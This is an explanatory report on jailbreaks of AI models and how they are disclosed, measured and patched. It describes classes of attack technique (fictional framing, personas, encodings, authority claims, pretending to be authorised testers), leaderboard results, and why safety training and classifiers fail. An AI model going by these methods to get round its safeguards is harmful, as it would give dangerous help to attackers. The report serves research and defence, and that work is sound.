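# Responsible disclosure of AI jailbreaks and the testing of withheld techniques by outside experts

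## What is a universal jailbreak, and what does responsible disclosure mean?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that makes its safeguards fail, so that the model gives help its developer meant to block. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though safeguards are improving. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, Anthropic says that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

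Suppose someone finds a technique that seems to work on every leading AI model, for requests that all the developers try hard to block. That person has to decide whom to tell, if anyone, how long to keep the technique private, and what the public should eventually learn. The standard practice in software security is called responsible disclosure or coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Whether this practice suits AI models depends partly on what the person has found, and the usual name for such a technique, a "universal jailbreak", has two meanings.

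### The layers a jailbreak must pass

Developers use several safeguards because they expect each one to fail occasionally. One of these, safety training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The refusals come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so this safeguard is present wherever the model runs.

Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check prompts or answers and block the harmful ones. When a request triggers the cybersecurity classifier on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and an older, less capable model answers instead. Anthropic sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this deliberate over-blocking the safety margin. For example, people who defend networks routinely scan systems that are open to the public, but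 Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of requests in the low-risk category that includes such scanning.

Account monitoring happens too late to stop a user from reading an answer, but developers can use it to learn that a jailbreak technique is in circulation and which accounts are using it. In May 2025, Anthropic described running more powerful classifiers offline to identify jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Developers also control who gets access to a model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners.

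So the claim that a jailbreak "works" is incomplete. A prompt may get past the model's training but be caught by a classifier, or it may get past both and leave evidence that gets the account closed. Some techniques get past every safeguard but do not matter. For example, techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) do not concern Anthropic, which publishes those instructions itself.

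### Two senses of "universal"

Developers normally call a jailbreak universal when it works across a wide range of queries on a single model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and yields highly detailed and specific harmful information. They are worried about non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and each part of the definition reflects this concern. The technique has to be reliable because a novice cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. It has to cover most queries because making a weapon takes many steps, and a gap at any of them may stop the work. The answers have to be detailed because general knowledge is available elsewhere. A jailbreak that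 meets these conditions provides uplift, which is what a jailbroken model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.

A universal jailbreak in this sense only has to work across a single domain. A technique that works on nearly all chemistry questions but fails on computer hacking would qualify. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that someone can reuse, as opposed to a one-off toxic answer.

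OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* turns the idea of a universal jailbreak into a specific test. It is a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It opened in April 2026 with $25,000 for the first person to find one prompt that gets all five of its biological safety questions answered, starting from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000. The test is clear, but it does not quite match Sharma and colleagues' definition. Five questions are a small sample of a domain, and a method that writes a new prompt for each question could satisfy their definition but fail a contest that requires one prompt.

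The other sense of "universal" concerns how many companies' models a technique affects. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common system for reporting AI flaws, uses "universal flaws" for those that can affect many general-purpose AI systems at the same time. It cites a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues whose title uses "universal" to mean working on many requests and "transferable" to mean working across models.

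It is safest to use separate names for universal and cross-model jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful requests on a given model, while a cross-model jailbreak works on models from several developers. A technique can have one property without the other. A trick that gets five companies' chatbots to swear is cross-model but far from universal, and a technique that defeats every chemistry safeguard on one model may fail on all the others. The person with the apparently unstoppable technique is claiming both properties, and a few striking answers from each model would be weak evidence for either. Breadth on one model mostly determines how much harm the technique could do there, while the spread across models determines how many companies need to be told.

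### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic divided the jailbreaks of a single model into finer classes after a reported bypass of Fable 5 led to the model's suspension for some weeks in June 2026. To illustrate the classes without dangerous content, this report uses an invented exam board that offers pupils a revision chatbot. The board must keep this year's papers secret. As a precaution, its classifier also blocks questions about last year's papers, which are public.

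- A minor jailbreak gets the chatbot to discuss last year's maths paper. The classifier should have stopped it, but the pupil has only strayed into the safety margin and no secret is out.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the answer to question 4 of this year's maths paper, and only that.
- A universal jailbreak is a way of asking that gets the answer to almost any question on any of this year's papers.

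Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. At the end of June 2026, in an assessment of its own product, it placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in the minor class and said that nobody had yet found a universal one.

The labels also mix two things, how many behaviours a technique unlocks and how harmful those behaviours are. When the trouble over Fable 5 began, Anthropic referred to a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Two and a half weeks later, the company was calling the same kind of finding minor. Both descriptions can be true. A narrow technique can be harmless, like getting the exam chatbot to discuss one old question, or very harmful. Anthropic allows for the harmful case in a later draft, where one sufficiently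 dangerous output can raise the severity of a technique that does nothing else.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The guides of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, give the standard description of the software practice. One of them, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Longpre and colleagues define an AI "flaw" in nearly the same words but widen the policy to cover safety and other undesirable effects. A jailbreak is plainly a flaw by that definition. It is also a vulnerability if a rule against explaining nerve agents counts as a security policy, and companies can reasonably differ on that.

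An ordinary software case runs roughly as follows.

1. Report. The finder documents the problem well enough for a stranger to reproduce it and sends the report to the vendor, meaning the company that makes the product, or to a coordinator if the vendor is hard to reach.
2. Acknowledgement. The vendor confirms that the report has arrived. This sounds trivial, but vendors fail at it often enough that CERT/CC has separate advice on what to do about an unresponsive one.
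3. Confirmation. The vendor's analysts check that the problem is real and rank it against everything else in the queue. Some reports are too vague to act on, and others describe something that the vendor is already fixing.
4. Fix. The vendor prepares and tests a patch, or a workaround if a patch is not possible. The finder can check that it really closes the hole.
5. Embargo. Until an agreed date, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it private.
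6. Advisory. The vendor, the finder or a coordinator publishes a notice describing the flaw and the remedy, and the organisations that run the software install the fix.
7. Credit. The published account names the finder. For someone who reports outside a paid programme, this may be the only reward.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that embargoes usually last a few months. Both have a stake in the matter, since Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Complicated flaws and cases with many parties need longer embargoes, but CERT/CC points out that a leak becomes more likely as an embargo lengthens and more people join it. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner.

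Coordinated disclosure grew out of a dispute over when to publish security flaws. Advocates of full disclosure wanted to publish all the details without waiting for a fix, arguing that users deserve to know they are exposed and that publicity forces slow companies to act. Vendors had reason to prefer silence, which protects their customers from copycat attacks and the vendors themselves from embarrassment. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives the main objection to immediate publication, which is that knowledge of a flaw can help attackers when the people running the software have no remedy. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder agrees to delay publication and the vendor can no longer suppress the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this a "hard-won compromise". It has never been reduced to fixed rules, and CERT/CC still describes disclosure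 as a "wicked problem", one whose requirements are incomplete, contradictory and changing.

CERT/CC has worked as a coordinator since 1988. A coordinator is a third party that passes a report to all affected vendors and manages the embargo. It can also check the report, help to set priorities, draft advice and publish the advisory. Finders turn to a coordinator when they lack the time or experience to run a case, when they are in dispute with the vendor, when major infrastructure is at stake, or when the flaw affects many vendors. With one finder and ten vendors, there are 55 possible pairs of correspondents, but only eleven lines of communication are needed if everyone goes through a coordinator.

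### Three assumptions from software

Responsible disclosure depends on an identifiable maker who can act on a report, a fix that works, and users who receive it. These conditions usually hold well enough for ordinary software, but each can fail for AI models.

When a universal jailbreak affects one company's model, that company is the obvious one to tell. A cross-model jailbreak may need to be reported to several companies that compete with one another. If the technique also works on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the people who could act on a report include everyone who hosts a copy.

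Jailbreaks may be harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. A programmer can often find the faulty lines of code and replace them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observes that flaws in machine-learning models are harder to pin down because data rather than a programmer's logic shapes the models. Anthropic likewise thinks that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, saying that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak. The two views may differ less than they appear to, since blocking a known technique is easier than removing the weakness behind it.

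Fixes can be easier or harder to deliver for AI than for other software, depending on how the model is released. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change a classifier and protect every user at once, without anyone having to install anything. The developer of an open-weight model can release a new version, but old copies keep working, and someone who wants a jailbreakable model has good reason to keep one.

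Officials still favour the software approach despite these difficulties. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both support public disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They add that sorting the incoming reports could take a lot of resources, and that a developer needs sound basic security before starting a programme.

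### What the finder can do

Someone who has a universal jailbreak can stay silent, sell it, tell one developer, tell all of them, show it to chosen experts, or publish it. They can also do several of these in turn. In coordinated disclosure, for example, they tell the developers, wait, and then publish.

A researcher who stays silent keeps the technique out of circulation only until someone else finds it, and CERT/CC warns that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too. Selling the technique may pay best. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic sees a risk that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

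Telling one developer about a jailbreak may get one model fixed. It also means admitting to having probed for harmful outputs, which breaks the developers' usage policies, so a careful finder will look for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so other affected developers may not hear about the jailbreak unless the finder writes to each of them. AI researchers more than once asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that involved several companies, and the answer was often several different systems, each with its own requirements.

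Many finders skip all this and post on social media. Full disclosure reaches every developer at once, but it also reaches attackers. A finder could instead announce the discovery and withhold the method, which gives attackers much less to work with but leaves outsiders unable to judge the claim. In a staged expert release, the finder tries to solve this problem by showing the technique to chosen experts before any public release. They can test it on several models and say whether it works as claimed, though each expert is another person who could leak it.

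## How widely does one jailbreak work?

An expert who receives a supposedly universal technique has to try it on many requests and on more than one model. For each model, the expert applies the technique to a set of harmful requests that the model ought to refuse, and a judge decides which answers really give harmful help. The technique's success rate is the share of requests that get such answers, and the technique counts as universal on that model if the rate passes some threshold.

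### How scoring rules change the verdict

Testers have to choose the threshold, the judge and the number of tries, and these choices can decide the result. Take the exam board's chatbot again, and suppose a pupil tries one technique on 20 questions from this year's secret papers. A strict judge accepts only answers that would earn full marks, while a lenient judge accepts anything that engages with the question. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

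| Scoring rule | Questions unlocked | Universal at a 50% threshold? | Universal at a 75% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, strict judge | 8 of 20 (40%) | No | No |
| One try, lenient judge | 12 of 20 (60%) | Yes | No |
| Five tries, strict judge | 13 of 20 (65%) | Yes | No |
| Five tries, lenient judge | 17 of 20 (85%) | Yes | Yes |

The pupil used the same technique on the same chatbot throughout. Someone could cite the bottom row to call the technique universal, and the exam board could cite the top row in reply.

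Allowing retries raises a jailbreak's chance of success. If each try works with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A technique that works one time in five would succeed on about 67% of goals if the tester allowed five tries. Real models may refuse some goals every time, in which case retries help less than this.

Whether retries should count depends on the attacker. A pupil who can recognise a correct answer can keep asking until one appears. This does not work for a novice trying to make a weapon, who cannot tell which answer is correct. Each failed try also gives the developer another chance to notice the account through monitoring.

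A tester also needs many more than five questions to measure a technique's success rate with any precision. On a five-question test like OpenAI's bug bounty, a technique that works on 75% of questions would have about a 24% chance of getting answers to all five in a single run.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran this kind of test on the leading models of four companies. They did the work at FAR.AI, which also does testing for developers and so may have working relationships with companies it ranks. Before publication, the team sent the developers an unredacted version so they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards.

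The team began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and the team developed a few itself. Twenty-three of the blocks carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document, and 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the request's form, by encoding it or turning it into an image, and the last six are scripted follow-up messages. The blocks fit together in more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

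The 360 goals were split evenly among five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests with no stated bad intent. Outside specialists checked that these requests made scientific sense and had little legitimate use. They disagreed somewhat about the chemistry and explosives requests, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge. The other half of the goals were less technical but plainly harmful.

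Running every combination on every goal would have required too many tests, so the team screened the combinations in three rounds. A combination had to succeed on at least half of eight goals in a domain, then on at least half of 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. The first round alone took 240,000 tests across the four models, so three automated graders judged the answers. They checked whether an answer complied with the request, whether it stayed on the subject, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained.

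A combination counted as universal if it reached 75% in at least one domain. The results for the four flagship models were:

| Model and developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
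| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones, and more of them worked in three or more domains. But the expert mostly did better in places where random search already did well. Timm and colleagues take this to mean that expertise made attacks on existing weak points more effective but didn't uncover new kinds of weakness.

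Grok 4.5 gave some harmful answers even without a jailbreak. When the team repeated each of the 360 plain requests ten times, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one request, and Fable 5 for none.

Newer models were not always safer. The team also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, and found no universal jailbreaks on either. The ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

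The automatic judge made mistakes, most of which made the models look safer than they were. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the judge. After rechecking the disagreements, they found that it had wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, including about a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on every biology goal would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses cannot always be spread evenly, since ten techniques passed in biology on Grok 4.3, but a zero in the biology column is still weaker evidence than it looks.

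Judge error is a less likely explanation for the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The red team also read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks after the recheck.

The cost estimates also need careful reading because they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, tries combinations at random, drops the weak ones early and stops at the first universal jailbreak. Where the team found no universal jailbreak, it calculated a lower limit from the number of failures. That limit applies only to random combinations of these 67 building blocks, so breaking GPT-5.6 Sol by another method could cost less than the estimated "over $14,000". The order of the models stayed the same when the team varied the threshold between 60% and 90%, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

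The judge did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Earlier research found that jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, which would reduce the danger. Timm and colleagues reply that this loss disappears as models become more capable, citing *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers.

### What determined experts find

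The leaderboard covers only fixed techniques, not attacks adjusted to how a particular model responds. Timm and colleagues expect those attacks to work better against the strongest models. Experts at AISI, the UK institute, develop attacks of this kind. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and these jailbreaks reliably produce forbidden information that is almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model with no safeguards would give.

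AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. The expert needed ten minutes for the earlier system and over seven hours for the later one, roughly a fortyfold increase. The expert used a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but had to invent a technique for the later one. AISI does not name the systems, so they may come from different developers, which could explain part of the difference.

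Progress against jailbreaks also depends on the subject. Davies says jailbreaking a model takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He says the time might range from about 30 minutes to about five hours across different providers' latest models. A company could truthfully report a large improvement in preventing biological misuse while users posted easy jailbreaks for something else.

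The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks where the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

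OpenAI searched much harder for such weaknesses before releasing its next model. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it used over 700,000 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, and they did not appear to reduce the model's skill. This account of AISI's findings comes from Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's summary of the system card. AISI's blog lists no post about the finding. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported.

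FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found one every time it looked. Both results can be right because the tests differed. FAR.AI tried mostly public techniques in short exchanges, after OpenAI had mitigated the attacks that AISI reported. AISI's experts were free to develop new techniques, and these kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools. The leaderboard shows that OpenAI has dealt with common attacks, and AISI's work shows that skilled people could still bypass the safeguards before launch. Neither result shows how long a skilled attacker would need to jailbreak the current model.

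*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested adaptive attacks, in which one AI model attacks another and rewrites its prompts after refusals. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. The most effective type of attack succeeded on 5.0% of goals against Fable 5. Because the attacker could write new prompts for each goal, a success shows that someone can extract a particular answer, not that one technique works across a whole domain. The 5.0% rate is also far below what any universal jailbreak would need.

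### Why a technique can carry over between developers

The leaderboard contains some evidence that jailbreaks work across models. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, certain building blocks consistently raised success rates across domains, while others helped in some domains but did little or nothing in others. If the totals of 385 universal combinations on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the same 500 expert combinations, at least 116 must have been universal on both models, though perhaps in different domains.

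One likely reason a jailbreak works on more than one model is that companies train their models to follow instructions in similar ways. A useful assistant can adopt a persona, complete an unfinished document, read encoded text and obey standing instructions from a developer. A technique that abuses one of these abilities does not depend on who built the model. The leaderboard indirectly supports this explanation, since many of the expert's combinations worked on two models even though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model.

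If several companies mostly train their models to refuse requests in plain language, a disguised request may get past all of them. Timm and colleagues suggest that a user can change a request into a form the model has had less safety training against. They did not examine the companies' training, however, so it is a plausible guess that different developers' safety training leaves the same gaps.

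Similar training data could also help jailbreaks carry over, because models that learn from much of the same public text may interpret an unusual prompt in similar ways. OpenAI lists publicly available internet material among the sources for GPT-5.6, and other developers draw on the internet too. The models therefore have some data in common, but the leaderboard did not test whether this makes jailbreaks carry over.

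Another possible explanation is that both models were poorly defended. Of the expert's combinations, 77% worked on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, about 178 combinations would be expected to work on both. The guaranteed minimum overlap of 116 is lower than that, so it is not evidence of a common cause. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources companies put into them. Using results from a public attack competition, it found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

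Separating these causes would require comparing models that differ in only one respect, such as two with the same data but different safety training. Outside testers cannot arrange that with commercial systems. Someone who finds a technique that works on several models can report that it carries over without knowing why, but will have trouble predicting which other models it will work on.

### Where transfer fails

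Exact prompts often fail on other models. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they used because they expected developers to have blocked widely circulated wording. They believe that the underlying mechanism transfers, but that an attacker has to build a new prompt around it. An expert who tests only the finder's original wording might therefore conclude too soon that a technique is harmless on another model.

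Separate safety classifiers are a bigger obstacle to reusing a jailbreak than a model's safety training is. A technique that gets past one model's safety training may work because of behavior that other models share, but another company's classifier has its own training and its own rules about what to block. Even within one company, a classifier may cover biology and leave other subjects to the model's own refusals.

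FAR.AI's results fit this explanation fairly well. The team sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often each company's system blocked them before the model began to answer. Anthropic's system blocked all of them on Fable 5. Google's blocked nearly all the biology requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks, and SpaceXAI's showed a similar gap on Grok 4.5. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models, but it did find universal jailbreaks for both explosives and cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

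The match is far from perfect. OpenAI's system blocked few of the plain chemistry requests before GPT-5.6 Sol began to answer, yet the team found no universal chemistry jailbreak. Blocking at the start is only part of OpenAI's defence, as it also trains the model to refuse and runs classifiers that can stop an answer partway through. SpaceXAI's system blocked 39% of the chemistry requests, but chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok 4.5. The judge's poor record in biology may also explain some of the missing biological jailbreaks.

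Testing a model without its outer safeguards can give a misleading idea of how well a jailbreak transfers. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 tests the model directly, without the full set of protections that customers encounter. This is a sensible way to measure safety training, but a technique that succeeds there may fail in the product. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that biology experts found the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information when it ran without those outer safeguards.

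Jailbreaks transfer more easily to open-weight models because whoever runs a copy can switch off the classifiers. Davies estimates that these models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Success on an open-weight model is therefore poor evidence that a technique will work on a well-defended commercial one. The technique may also add little danger on open-weight models, since AISI says that basic methods can already remove their refusals cheaply.

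## Why are jailbreaks hard to patch?

Suppose a website lets anyone log in with a blank password because the program never checks for an empty field. Once a programmer adds the check, every blank password fails. A test can confirm the repair, and the rest of the website works as before.

A developer teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests, such as some questions about nerve agents, by training it on many requests that it should refuse and many that it should answer, until the model mostly treats them differently. No line of code states the rule the model has learned, so the developer cannot look up which requests it will refuse. The developer can train the model to refuse a request that it wrongly answered, but the model may still answer similar requests or start refusing harmless ones.

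When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version of their classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The apparent jailbreak came from a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged an answer. A programmer can fix that kind of error permanently, but when a classifier misjudges a prompt, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

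### Two causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken*. They tested models that are now several generations old, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, but researchers still cite both causes, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from them.

One cause is that a model's objectives compete. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in normal use, but an attacker can write a prompt that sets them against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to what the training rewards. They use the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds. In simplified form, its training maximises

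approval − β × (drift from the original model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. Safety enters only through the approval term, while the other two terms hold the model close to what it was before safety training. The training can therefore give up some safety in exchange for the rest. A larger model or more data does not change this.

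To test the idea, Wei and colleagues compared prompts that created such a conflict with nearly identical prompts that did not. With one kind of conflict, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven of 32 requests, compared with two without the conflict. With another kind, it gave harmful answers to eight, compared with none. The samples are small, but the prompts with a conflict got more harmful answers in both comparisons.

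The other cause is that safety training covers less ground than the model's abilities, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. A model first learns from an enormous range of text and picks up skills nobody planned for. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. If a harmful request arrives in a form the model understands but safety training never covered, the model may answer it. Timm and colleagues' guess about why jailbreaks carry over between developers' models is a version of this explanation.

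More capable models can be more vulnerable to some jailbreaks. When Wei and colleagues sent requests in a common text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand them. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests. GPT-4 resisted role-play attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but developers have to cover each new ability in safety training.

Wei and colleagues could not see the companies' training data, so their evidence for both causes is indirect. They thought that removing the conflict between objectives might require teaching models human values from the start of training rather than adding them at the end. No company could make that change to how it builds models in response to a single report.

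### Retraining the model

The most direct repair is to train the model to refuse requests that use the reported technique, but this can leave it open to other techniques. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. It even refused a harmless question asked through role play. But for each of their 32 harmful requests, at least one other technique worked.

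Retraining can also block the examples in a report without blocking the method behind them. For example, a pupil might get this year's exam answers from the exam board's chatbot by asking it to write a marking guide that contains them. If the board trains the chatbot to refuse a hundred such prompts, the chatbot may learn to refuse requests for marking guides instead of learning never to reveal the answers in any document. The pupil can then ask for a different kind of document. If the board trains the chatbot to refuse documents of every kind, teachers can no longer use it to write worksheets.

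Jailbreaks are harder to patch because attackers can combine techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* argues that techniques a model resists individually may still succeed together. Timm and colleagues' building blocks alone allow far too many combinations for a developer to train against each one.

### Adding a classifier

Adding a classifier or making an existing one stricter is often quicker than changing the model itself. Anthropic added a new classifier after the reported bypass of Fable 5. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

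False alarms matter a great deal because harmful requests are rare. In this invented example, a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and considers a stricter classifier:

| | Current classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests it detects | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests it blocks | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 99 |
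| Harmless requests blocked | About 10,000 | About 50,000 |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The stricter classifier blocks four more harmful requests, but also about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each additional harmful request. This could be worthwhile if the four requests would have helped someone make a nerve agent, but clearly not if they would have produced rude jokes. So a developer can reasonably choose not to fully block a mild jailbreak, even when it knows how.

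A classifier also can't detect a harmful request written in an encoding it can't decode. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. But a classifier as capable as the model could cost about as much to run, and it would have to check every request.

### Monitoring and banning accounts

Even a classifier that blocks a technique 99% of the time does not stop someone who keeps trying. Suppose an attacker makes 100 tries, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

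Monitoring changes this calculation by limiting the number of tries. If the developer closes the account after ten tries, the attacker's chance of success falls to just under 10%, and getting back to 63% would take ten accounts. Monitoring helps even more when the attacker needs many answers. Someone who needs 20 answers, each with a 1% chance per try, would need about 2,000 tries on average, leaving many blocked requests for the developer to notice.

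An attacker may also learn from each refusal and write a better prompt, which is another reason to close accounts early.

Bans also have limits, since a banned user can try to open another account. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic discovered through monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The newspaper adds that experts see flaws in this defence, since companies must track a huge volume of activity around the world and do not want to ban legitimate users.

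### Removing an ability

A jailbreak cannot extract dangerous information that a model does not contain. Removing such information is an attractive fix for some topics, such as how to make a nerve agent, because hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a chatbot about them.

Blocking the whole topic is much less attractive for cybersecurity. Anthropic wants defenders to use its models to find weaknesses in their own software, although the same skill could help an attacker prepare a break-in. Writing code that exploits a weakness is riskier, but professionals also do that every day to test clients' networks. In Anthropic's account, whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. The model usually has to rely on what the user says about both.

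The Indian Express reports that the security company LayerX found it could get Claude to attack a network by posing as authorised testers. Weeks after LayerX told Anthropic, the loophole was still open. Closing it might have stopped some attackers, but it could also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. A developer in this position may understand the jailbreak fully and still have no fix it wants to make.

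It is also hard to reliably remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) mentions a method that tries to do this, which attackers publicly broke within hours of its release. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes methods for making a model "unlearn" things among the defences that researchers regularly defeat.

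### Models that the developer cannot recall

Almost none of these repairs can be applied to an open-weight model after its release, because old copies keep working and whoever hosts a copy decides whether to run a classifier. The developer also cannot monitor use or ban accounts, because requests never pass through its servers. It can try to remove a dangerous ability before release, but cannot remove it from copies already in circulation. An embargo on a technique that works on open-weight models therefore cannot end with a fix for everyone, however long it lasts.

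Removing a model's refusals has also become easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told The Indian Express that this was very complicated a year earlier and that people can now do it from a phone.

### Evidence that defences are improving

Commercial models that run on a company's own servers give more reason for optimism, and Anthropic has published the most detailed results. Sharma and colleagues introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. To create the training data, an AI model uses a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content to write thousands of example requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

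Sharma and colleagues first offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The team then built a more usable version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The new version needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or 38,000 in every 10 million, although the sample was too small to show that the increase in refusals was real.

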